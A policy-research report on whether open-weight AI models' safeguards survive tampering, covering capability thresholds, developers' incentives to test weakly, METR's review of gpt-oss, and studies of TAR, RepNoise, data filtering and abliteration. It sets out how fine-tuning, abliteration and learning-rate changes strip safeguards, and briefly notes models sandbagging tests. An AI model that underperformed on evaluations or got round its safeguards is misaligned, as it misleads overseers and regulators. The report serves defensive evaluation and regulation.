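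Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous biology requests from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%.

If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest Llama, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. These figures are rough because 95% was the highest compliance rate and not every model reached it. They also understate how much more the larger model knows, because a model that guessed every answer would still score about 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest.

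With safeguards in place, effective dangerous capability stayed roughly constant as the Llama models grew. A legal trigger based on tests with safeguards in place might therefore never apply, however capable the model became. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss appeared soon afterwards, Thinking Machines has since fine-tuned Inkling before release, and Meta's current framework calls for fine-tuning tests.

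Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure is only a proxy. The accuracy questions are harmless, and a model that answers them well may do worse on dangerous requests, in which case the measure would overstate the danger. The researchers also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

Fine-tuning often made the models less useful too, lowering the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models, and editing the weights directly caused almost none. *C*(*B*) reflects the best attack available, so hindering one method does not lower it if another works just as well.

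### What the tests leave out

Most of the omissions in these studies make the measured *C*(*B*) too low. Attackers can improve a model without changing its weights by connecting it to better software. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser and a command line but acknowledged that more elaborate systems, which track progress and divide work among several copies of a model, might do better. Anyone can connect an old model to a new system, so the model's practical ability can keep rising after release.

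Retrieval (looking up information while answering) matters most for models trained on filtered data. Che et al. and Dombrowski et al. tested what models knew from memory, so a fair test of a filtered model should add a search tool and relevant documents. Much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology model came from better browsing.

Training methods also improve while the published weights stay the same. If better methods cut the cost of an attack by two-thirds each year, $100,000 would buy as much in two years as $900,000 buys today. A safeguard tested only against a $100,000 attack could then fail without anyone spending more. More generally, if attacks become *g* times more cost-effective each year, a test meant to remain valid for *t* years needs a budget of:

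*B* × *g*ᵗ

Nobody can know *g* in advance, so any such test has a limited shelf life.

Attackers may also have more resources or better data than the testers assumed. OpenAI warned that its training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. It also did not test whether restoring the filtered biology text would help. METR noted that a biology start-up could do major retraining for legitimate reasons and publish the result for others to build on, a case outside the study's scope.

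*EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes specialist retraining of gpt-oss in another field, using 1.6 million records from military documents and websites to train the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The retrained model matched or exceeded OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 on its developers' own military tests, including one on cyber operations. Those tests do not measure catastrophic risk, but the result suggests that training on a large specialist dataset can greatly improve a model's performance in a narrow field.

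In other respects, the gpt-oss study may overestimate what attackers could do. Few have training software as good as OpenAI's, and a high score on written questions does not mean that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. A common set of attacks would at least make results easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers one, with standard measures of harmful compliance and general ability after tampering. A regulator would still have to add tests for each hazard and update the attacks as better ones appear.

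## Developers who test too weakly to cross the line

Developers usually test their own models, and under the proposed rule they gain from a low score. They have to prove that a model's safeguards are durable before release only if the model scores above the danger threshold. Weak tests are also cheaper, so they attract developers who only want to save money as well as those who want to avoid having to prove durability.

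In the earlier example, a capability test cost $500,000 and proving durability cost $20 million. Suppose a model is above the threshold. A thorough test has a 90% chance of revealing this, and a weak test costing $100,000 has a 20% chance.

| | Cost of test | Chance of triggering the duty | Expected cost of the duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | $0.5m | 90% | $18m | $18.5m |
| Weak test | $0.1m | 20% | $4m | $4.1m |

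The weak test saves the developer $14.4 million. Only $400,000 of that comes from cheaper testing, and the rest comes from the chance of avoiding the durability requirement. A regulator who makes that requirement more expensive should therefore expect weaker capability tests, unless someone checks the tests.

Developers also have reasons to test well. They need to know what their models can do, and a disaster traced to a release could ruin them. But most of the harm would fall on other people, and Tse and colleagues point out that a developer cannot trace misuse once the weights are public.

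### How a dangerous model gets a low score

Under-elicitation is testing that brings out less of a model's ability than a capable attacker could. It can result from neglect, when testers lack time, skill or a standard to follow. It can also be deliberate, when a developer picks a test because it expects a low score. From outside, the two can look identical. Either way, it takes a few common forms:

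- Testers try only prompts and never fine-tune the model.
- They fine-tune it with a small budget or unsuitable data, or allow one attempt at each task where an attacker could make hundreds.
- They withhold tools such as a web browser or software for organising long tasks.
- They use benchmarks that cannot separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.
- The developer times or sizes the release so that the model falls just short of the threshold.

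A benchmark can fail because it is so hard that every model scores near zero, or so easy that every model scores near the top. When it is too easy, a developer can argue that its new model adds nothing to what existing models already do.

A developer can have legitimate reasons to build a model that stays under the threshold. If it publishes the smaller of two models and thorough tests confirm that the model is below the line, the rule has worked. But the rule fails if the gap is easy to close, for example if a developer publishes a model that scores 69 against a threshold of 70 and a month later releases software that raises the score to 75. Tse and colleagues would have developers retest after any material change in training, tools or release mode, which would catch this. If the pass mark is relative to models already published, a developer can also wait for a rival to publish an equally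 dangerous model and then claim that its own adds little risk.

Developers can also use chance to get a low score. Model M, in the earlier example, had nearly a three in ten chance of scoring below the threshold on a single 100-question test. A developer that ran three such tests, each with new questions, and reported only the lowest score would have a 64% chance of reporting a score below the threshold. Registering each test in advance and reporting every run would prevent this.

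Models can also sandbag, meaning they strategically underperform in tests. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), this makes them appear less capable or dangerous than they are.

### What developers report

The broadest evidence on current practice comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which miss risks specific to open weights. They proposed approaches suited to those risks and reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

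Casper and colleagues looked for tampering tests in the technical reports of the ten most downloaded language model families released in 2025, one from each organisation, and of several image and video generators. Only OpenAI, in its reporting on gpt-oss, described adversarial fine-tuning before release. The nine other language models included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Six of the ten language model reports did mention selecting training data for safety.

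Developers also seldom publish the comparison that would show how much capability their safeguards hide. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed companies' safety reports and found that they rarely included results from both before and after the developer added safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls testing under malicious fine-tuning uncommon.

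Some developers have done more since RAND's cut-off. Besides fine-tuning its Inkling models, Thinking Machines had outside organisations test them, with FAR.AI covering weapons and cyberattack and Apollo Research covering scheming and sabotage. Z.AI has helped write a framework under which worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before an open release.

These findings are good evidence of weak testing, or at least of weak reporting, but they do not show that developers chose weak tests to get low scores. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" of a practice does not mean a developer skipped it. They suggest that developers may not be using these techniques, may be using them without saying so, or may lack methods that work. Some models in their sample are also small enough that an expensive attack test would have been hard to justify.

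Neglect plausibly explains much of the weak testing to date. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for open releases, and the Singapore Consensus says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. No law yet requires durable safeguards on models that score above a threshold, so developers have had less to gain from a low score than they would under the proposed rule. Their past practice is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave under it. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests already gives developers an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

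Evidence that a developer tested weakly on purpose would include withholding a higher internal score, stopping a test as the result approached the threshold, and changing benchmarks after seeing the results. Outsiders can find this evidence only in internal records, so a durability law should require developers to keep complete test logs.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI let outsiders examine its fine-tuning tests before it released gpt-oss. METR, one of the reviewers, described its review in October 2025, about two months after the release. It worked from an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and meetings with OpenAI's researchers. METR reviewed the method but did not repeat the experiment.

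In METR's review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or add tests, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
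|---|---|---|
| Stronger elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI adopted eight of the recommendations by METR's count and nine by its own. METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. OpenAI described its imagined attacker more clearly, published results with refusals removed, and showed how scores on one evaluation changed with more compute at run time.

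Two of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct errors in laboratory protocols. METR considered it especially important because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. At METR's urging, OpenAI added training data that resembled the test more closely, using protocols into which o3 had inserted deliberate errors. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran every model, so outside review can lower scores as well as raise them.

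METR's main remaining doubt was about the threshold itself. It had asked for clear criteria for a High rating, and OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI changed the thresholds after seeing the scores. METR suggests a practical compromise in which a developer may update its thresholds but must share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

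METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

None of this suggests that OpenAI designed its tests to produce a low score. It ran an expensive attack on its own model and strengthened the attack when reviewers asked. But the reviewers had limited time and saw only what OpenAI chose to share, and a developer that wanted a low score could have offered them the same terms.

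### Requiring a minimum effort

A law could specify what every capability test must include, such as fine-tuning in the hazard domain, a browser and other common tools, a number of attempts per task, and a minimum budget. This would rule out the crudest forms of weak testing, and an inspector could check most of these requirements from logs and invoices.

The law should also make developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they start testing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave these assumptions unstated or inconsistent, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix this profile in advance, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial.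 They could then no longer dismiss a worrying result by deciding that the attacker they had simulated was unrealistically strong.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is less prescriptive. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) summarises its rules. Evaluations must target specific systemic risks, set out in risk scenarios, and show high scientific and technical rigour. They must match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, and the results of lighter tests determine whether the provider must run more extensive ones.

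The requirement to match the expected context matters most for open weights. A provider that publishes weights expects strangers to modify them, so a test without fine-tuning would be hard to reconcile with this rule. But these rules set no minimum for training steps, attempts or spending, so a provider could put little effort into fine-tuning and still claim to comply.

A team can meet a precise spending minimum and still test weakly by spending its whole budget on unsuitable data. METR asked for training material closer to ProtocolQA, which concerned the quality of the attack, and no spending requirement would have guaranteed that quality. A regulator could check the skill of a developer's team by giving it a reference model with a suppressed ability that other teams have already recovered. If the developer's team recovered much less of it, the regulator would have reason to distrust the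 team's result on the new model.

### Safety margins

A fixed safety margin below the danger threshold protects well against small measurement errors, but it does little about weak testing and can even reward it.

Suppose the threshold is 70 and a fixed margin of 5 points means the requirement begins at a score of 65. A model scores 66 after thorough fine-tuning but 40 when tested only with prompts. Its developer would have to prove durability after the thorough test, but not if it had used prompts alone.

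The margin should instead depend on the quality of the test. Let *S* be the measured score, *u* an allowance for what a test of that kind could have missed, and *T* the threshold. The requirement applies when:

*S* + *u* ≥ *T*

| Test of the same model | Score | With a fixed allowance of 5 | With an allowance based on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough fine-tuning | 66 | 71, requirement applies | 66 + 3 = 69, does not apply |
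| Prompts only | 40 | 45, does not apply | 40 + 40 = 80, requirement applies |

Weak testing no longer helps a developer when it raises the allowance by at least as much as it lowers the score. Here the weak test lowers the score by 26 points and raises the allowance by 37.

A regulator could set the allowances from experiments on comparable models. Che and colleagues found that tampering recovered up to 38 points more than the best prompting attack, but slightly less than that attack on the model with no suppressed knowledge. An allowance of 40 points for prompt-only tests would therefore be too large for some models. Their developers could avoid it by running a better test, which is what the regulator wants them to do.

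No reasonable allowance for weak testing can correct the score of a model that mostly refused to answer. Adding 40 points to a score of zero would still leave the model below a threshold of 70. The regulator should treat such a result as a missing measurement and require another test.

A large gap between a model's general and hazardous abilities is another warning sign. Developers often advertise high scores in science and programming. If a model performs near the frontier in those fields but poorly on a virology test, its developer may have filtered the training data successfully or tested the model badly. The regulator can ask for evidence of the filtering.

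### Outside testers

Having an independent team repeat the tests addresses the conflict of interest more directly, because that team need not gain from a low score. But to repeat a fine-tuning test before release, the team needs the model's weights. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and the model's internal states, which is more than METR had for its review.

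Sharing unreleased weights with a tester creates a risk of theft. That is a reasonable concern for a closed model but a weaker objection for a developer that plans to publish the same weights a few weeks later, though a leak would matter if the test then showed that the model was too dangerous to release. The tester could reduce the risk by working on the developer's own machines.

A regulator should also appoint the tester or run the tests itself, because a firm that depends on developers for work and access has a reason to be lenient. Public bodies already have some of the necessary expertise. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its abilities about eight months behind the frontier.

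*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that little is known about the Trump administration's voluntary safety review, but that it appears to exclude open-weight models. If so, the review omits the models for which a mistake is hardest to correct.

### What changes after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can repeat its tests. A university group can fine-tune the model with better data, and a government institute can try attacks that the developer omitted. With a closed model, outsiders usually depend on the company for access and may not be able to change the weights. Weak testing is therefore more likely to be exposed when the weights are open.

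But exposure through later testing comes too late to stop that release, because the developer cannot recall copies of the model. It can deter future careless releases, but it cannot replace good testing before release.

Penalties could strengthen the deterrent. The developer in the earlier example saves $14.4 million by using a weak test that misses the danger 80% of the time. If users later show that the model was above the threshold in half of those cases, the chance of punishment is 40%, so the fine would have to be at least $36 million to cancel the saving. Even the $3 million that New York allows for repeat offenders would reduce the expected saving by only $1.2 million.

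Large fines can be unfair because attacks improve after release. A developer should not be fined for failing to anticipate a technique nobody knew about. The regulator should ask whether an attack that was available at release and within the required budget would have revealed the danger. Developers that met the minimum effort and disclosed all their results should face little or no penalty, even if the model later proves more dangerous than they thought.

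A small laboratory may be unable to pay a fine, and a foreign one may ignore it. Researchers who discover a dangerous biological ability in a model may rightly hesitate to publish the details. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers impose legal terms or technical obstacles on good-faith safety research. A penalty scheme would need a confidential way to report results to the regulator and legal protection for people who use it.

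### How much testing a regulator can demand

More testing will not remove all the uncertainty. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A regulator who demanded proof of safety could therefore keep asking for tests indefinitely.

EU law sets a limit through the principle of proportionality, which Mougan and colleagues apply to AI evaluations. Many of them work for European institutions, though they write in a personal capacity. A required evaluation has to meet three conditions:

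- It is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to that risk, scientifically rigorous and sensitive enough to detect changes in ability.
- It is necessary if no less burdensome test would be equally effective.
- It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which code contains the flaw, so failing is good evidence that a model lacks the ability, but passing is only weak evidence that it has it. BountyBench is closer to real working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws under more realistic conditions and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there were signs of higher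 risk.

This approach spares developers of harmless models an expensive test, but it needs a change for open weights. Mougan and colleagues reason that a model which clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in the real world. That holds when the model lacks the ability, but not when a safeguard has only suppressed it. In experiments by Che and colleagues, a few steps of fine-tuning often restored knowledge that prompts had barely recovered. The first, inexpensive round of testing for an open-weight model should therefore include a small fine-tuning attack, which few developers could credibly call an excessive burden.

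Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size and release strategy. A small developer's size is a good reason to give it public funding or a free government test, but a poor reason to accept a weaker test, because its published weights are as dangerous as anyone else's. They would also consider how far the provider created its own constraints. A company that announces a launch date and leaves two weeks for testing should not be able to cite lack of time.

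They offer no formula for when testing should stop, and they regard how to balance the information testing provides against its burden as an open research problem. But they give considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are adequately confident, in line with the precautionary principle in EU law. For open weights, one workable rule would be to keep testing while each round of stronger attacks still raises the score appreciably, and to set the safety margin based on how much the last round added to it.

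## How much fine-tuning present safeguards withstand

A durability requirement is workable only if some safeguard can meet it. The strongest published result comes from filtering pretraining data, which protected a small model against fine-tuning that used roughly $70 of computing. Safeguards added to a finished model have lasted a few hundred training steps at best, and small changes to an attack have often defeated them sooner.

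### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start by suppressing hazardous knowledge with a conventional method, which trains the model to turn hazardous text into random internal signals. An attacker could easily undo this safeguard on its own. The developers then repeat a cycle 750 times:

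1. They fine-tune the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. They measure how much hazardous knowledge the attacked version has regained.
3. They adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. They keep the original's handling of harmless text close to what it was before.

The training looks for weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

*a* × average of *R*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *H*(*θ*)

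*R* is high when an attacked version has regained hazardous knowledge, and *H* is high when the original model has lost harmless ability. The weights *a* and *b* set the priority between resisting tampering and preserving harmless ability. For biology and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted tamper resistance four times as heavily.

The choice of *R* made a large difference. Maximising the attacker's errors disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attack recovered. Training the attacked version to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better.

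"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table gives scores on the WMDP questions, where guessing earns 25%. LLMU was the most durable of the four other methods tested.

| Field | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, on average | LLMU after attack, on average |
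|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These averages include some failures. TAR was less reliable against attacks that train only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates (which control how far each step moves the weights) that were not used in its training. It also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average.

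TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, and a regulator could not treat it as a working safeguard for them. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

### When other researchers repeat the attack

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that safeguards reported to withstand fine-tuning can fail when someone else tests them. They examined TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model to turn harmful questions and answers into internal noise, and its developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

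Qi and colleagues reran that attack with the same model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples so each run would differ slightly. They ran it five times at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the most successful of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as one with no protection.

TAR had the same weakness. Its developers reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

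An attacker's best fine-tuning run matters more than the average because the attacker can discard the failures. If one run in five succeeds, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A durability test should therefore repeat each attack several times and count the most successful attempt.

Qi and colleagues made their attacks more consistent by using standard training software instead of the developers' own, and more consistent still by adjusting the learning-rate schedule. Much of TAR's protection had come from disruption in the first few steps of an attack, and the new schedule largely removed that disruption. Fine-tuning on text that TAR was not meant to affect also restored much of the biology score, so an attacker might not need hazardous data.

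One version of TAR only appeared to remove biology knowledge from the model. The model's biology score was near 25% in the standard test format but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in its normal chat format. TAR's developers had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities, and they released a corrected version without this flaw.

The corrected version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology, 32% against 22% on one test.

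According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa's team claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps in an earlier version of its paper. In the version presented at the ICLR conference, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

Qi and colleagues leave open the possibility of durable safeguards, but they want developers to specify which attacks a safeguard covers. They compare this to the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An attack budget would similarly specify the attacks a model's safeguards are meant to withstand.

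Random variation is still a problem in newer work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) compares RepNoise with a method called BECON over three runs that differ only in random seed. Under one attack, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2, while BECON's scores were all between 32.9 and 34.3. The first run alone would make RepNoise look far safer, but the two methods' average scores are almost equal.

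### Leaving hazardous text out of training

A model that never learned something has no suppressed knowledge for an attacker to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models from scratch on filtered text. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built the filter in stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats.
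2. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training text.
3. The strong version of the filter discarded everything else. A weaker version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which readmitted those it judged harmless.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the training computation. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including an unfiltered one for comparison, and found no loss of ability outside biology.

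Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer. To measure the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test that does not show the model the options together, and on that version the filtered models scored no better than chance.

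For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models for two passes over the biology documents that had supplied the filter's key terms. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so the full 305 million tokens took about 9,300 steps, which the researchers round to 10,000. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training a small set of added weights.

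The filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood. The attack ended there because the planned training was complete, so 10,000 steps is a lower limit on how much of that attack the safeguard could withstand.

Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning, which can remove a safeguard by accident. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not increase their knowledge of biological threats. The same fine-tuning quickly made circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text, ineffective.

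The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use the removed information when a prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

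How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document may gain little from a model that repeats it. This argument is persuasive for simple facts, but less so when the hard part is combining many documents or applying them to a laboratory problem. The questions tested neither of these.

Filtering training data also seems to work better against some hazards than others. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of training documents, so a model trained without them lacks that knowledge. But a willingness to produce abuse or comply with harmful requests does not depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues attacked another group's models, which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist the attacks better than unfiltered models.

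The team also trained models on false biology, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to restore. This had no clear advantage over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

These models were small, and the researchers deliberately kept them modest. They trained them only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on the standard biology test, and didn't make them into chat assistants. The nearest evidence from a larger model is less encouraging, because OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss-120b's training data seemed to make little difference after fine-tuning. But that filter was much less strict, so the result doesn't show that strict filtering would fail at that size.

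### What the attack on the filtered models cost

Published estimates of the cost of fine-tuning attacks on this scale range from tens of dollars to about $200. Each run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate used in earlier examples, a run costs about $68.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a lower figure:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (305 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

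A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the run in about nine hours, for $18. The researchers' run was slower because it used only about a tenth of the chips' peak speed, as is common when a team has no reason to optimise a short experiment.

The $200 figure comes from *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which doesn't show how it was calculated. It would be consistent with one run at a rental price of about $6 per chip-hour, or three runs at $2 per chip-hour.

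Casper and colleagues gave the lower figure for attacks of thousands of steps in general, which they thought might take only minutes. An attacker who could spread 34 chip-hours evenly across 200 chips would cut the time from 17 hours to about ten minutes for the same $68. The estimates therefore differ mainly in rental price, efficiency and the number of runs.

These estimates of computing cost all leave out the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues report that creating the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good material. On those figures, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. But the $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, and an attacker who could use published papers would pay much less. Nobody has measured how well a cheap dataset would work against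 a filtered model.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps means little on its own. Someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. The $100,000 budget in the earlier example would pay for nearly 1,500 runs of this attack, or for one far larger attack. The test did not measure how a filtered model would hold up against either. Costs will also change with model size and over time.

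### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* applied a much wider search to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying nine kinds of tampering on each and adjusting the settings of each attack over 40 trials. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a damaged model is of little use to a criminal even if it agrees to everything.

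Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. The most harmful attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74, including on the five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences such as TAR and circuit breaking.

This is strong evidence against relying on refusals, but it has little bearing on filtering. The researchers measured whether models agreed to harmful requests and chose not to focus on safeguards that withhold dangerous knowledge from a model. A model trained on filtered data could agree to help with a weapon and still give useless advice.

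*TamperBench* also cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing a safeguard often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best safeguards of the same kinds withstand several hundred steps when independent teams attack them.

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

There may be a mathematical reason why so many of these safeguards fail. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats them as ways of slowing the attacker's training. Rosati, the lead author, had earlier developed RepNoise.

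Training lowers a model's error by moving its weights downhill in small steps. Where the slope changes sharply, large steps overshoot, so the attacker has to take smaller ones and needs more of them. For the fastest standard method, under idealised conditions, the number of steps needed is roughly:

√(2*LD*² / *ε*)

*L* measures how sharply the slope can change, *D* is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, and *ε* is the error the attacker will accept. Making *L* 10,000 times larger would multiply the number of steps by 100.

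Rosati and colleagues built a safeguard called SpecDef on this principle. It enlarges selected values inside the model, which raises *L*, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. This makes the model much slower to train. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo SpecDef and a broad class of similar safeguards. The attack enlarges the model only linearly, so the defender cannot make the attack prohibitively expensive. Rosati and colleagues still consider such methods useful for preventing accidental damage, but they call for safeguards against determined attackers that work by means other than slowing training. Filtering appears to qualify, because the attacker has to supply knowledge that the model lacks.

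The same researchers attacked a range of existing safeguards on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At the lowest learning rate, 510 steps left TAR's biology score at about 31%, which would look like a success. At the four higher rates, an average of 66 to 126 steps raised it above 60%. Most of the other methods they tested failed in 20 to 75 steps at those rates. TAR made the attack longer, but a few dozen extra steps on a model this size take very little compute.

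### Tampering without training

Some attacks require no fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two of them: abliteration, which removes the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer.

Abliteration and prefilling were both tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two safeguards, TAR's refusal version and SEAM. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, so it offers little protection if the attacker never fine-tunes. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. Prefilling alone raised it by only four percentage points in each case.

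In the abliteration figures, a request counts as successful if any of 96 versions of the attack produced a harmful answer. Against SEAM, a single version chosen at random worked only 4% of the time. With ten versions the researchers had selected using other requests, the success rate was 70%, so trying all 96 was barely necessary.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that similar attacks greatly increased harmful answers from three other models. One was the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The other two had under 2 billion parameters, and one was protected by a self-destructive defence and the other by safety measures built into pretraining. The paper recommends testing prompts, internal signals and weights before release.

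Kuo and colleagues trained models to resist abliteration, but this cut the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%. They argue that any safeguard that leaves harmful knowledge in the model will remain vulnerable. A regulator should include training-free attacks such as abliteration in every durability test because they take little compute and an attacker would probably try them first.

### Comparing the results

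The table shows the fine-tuning each method withstood in its developers' tests. The costs cover only computing, at $2 per chip-hour. The RepNoise and TAR figures are rough upper estimates that assume passages of no more than 2,048 tokens, at most 64 passages per step for TAR, and the same chip efficiency as in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Method | Model size | Attack withstood | Approximate cost | What has defeated it |
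|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 7 billion | Up to 10,000 harmful examples | Under $5 | The same attack with shuffled examples |
| TAR for weapons knowledge | 8 billion | Most of 24 to 26 attacks, usually 500 steps | Under $20 | 66 to 126 steps at higher learning rates |
| TAR for refusals | 8 billion | Little better than ordinary refusal training | Not reported | Fine-tuning, or abliteration without training |
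| Filtered pretraining data | 6.9 billion | About 9,300 steps on 305 million tokens | About $70, plus data | Fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt |

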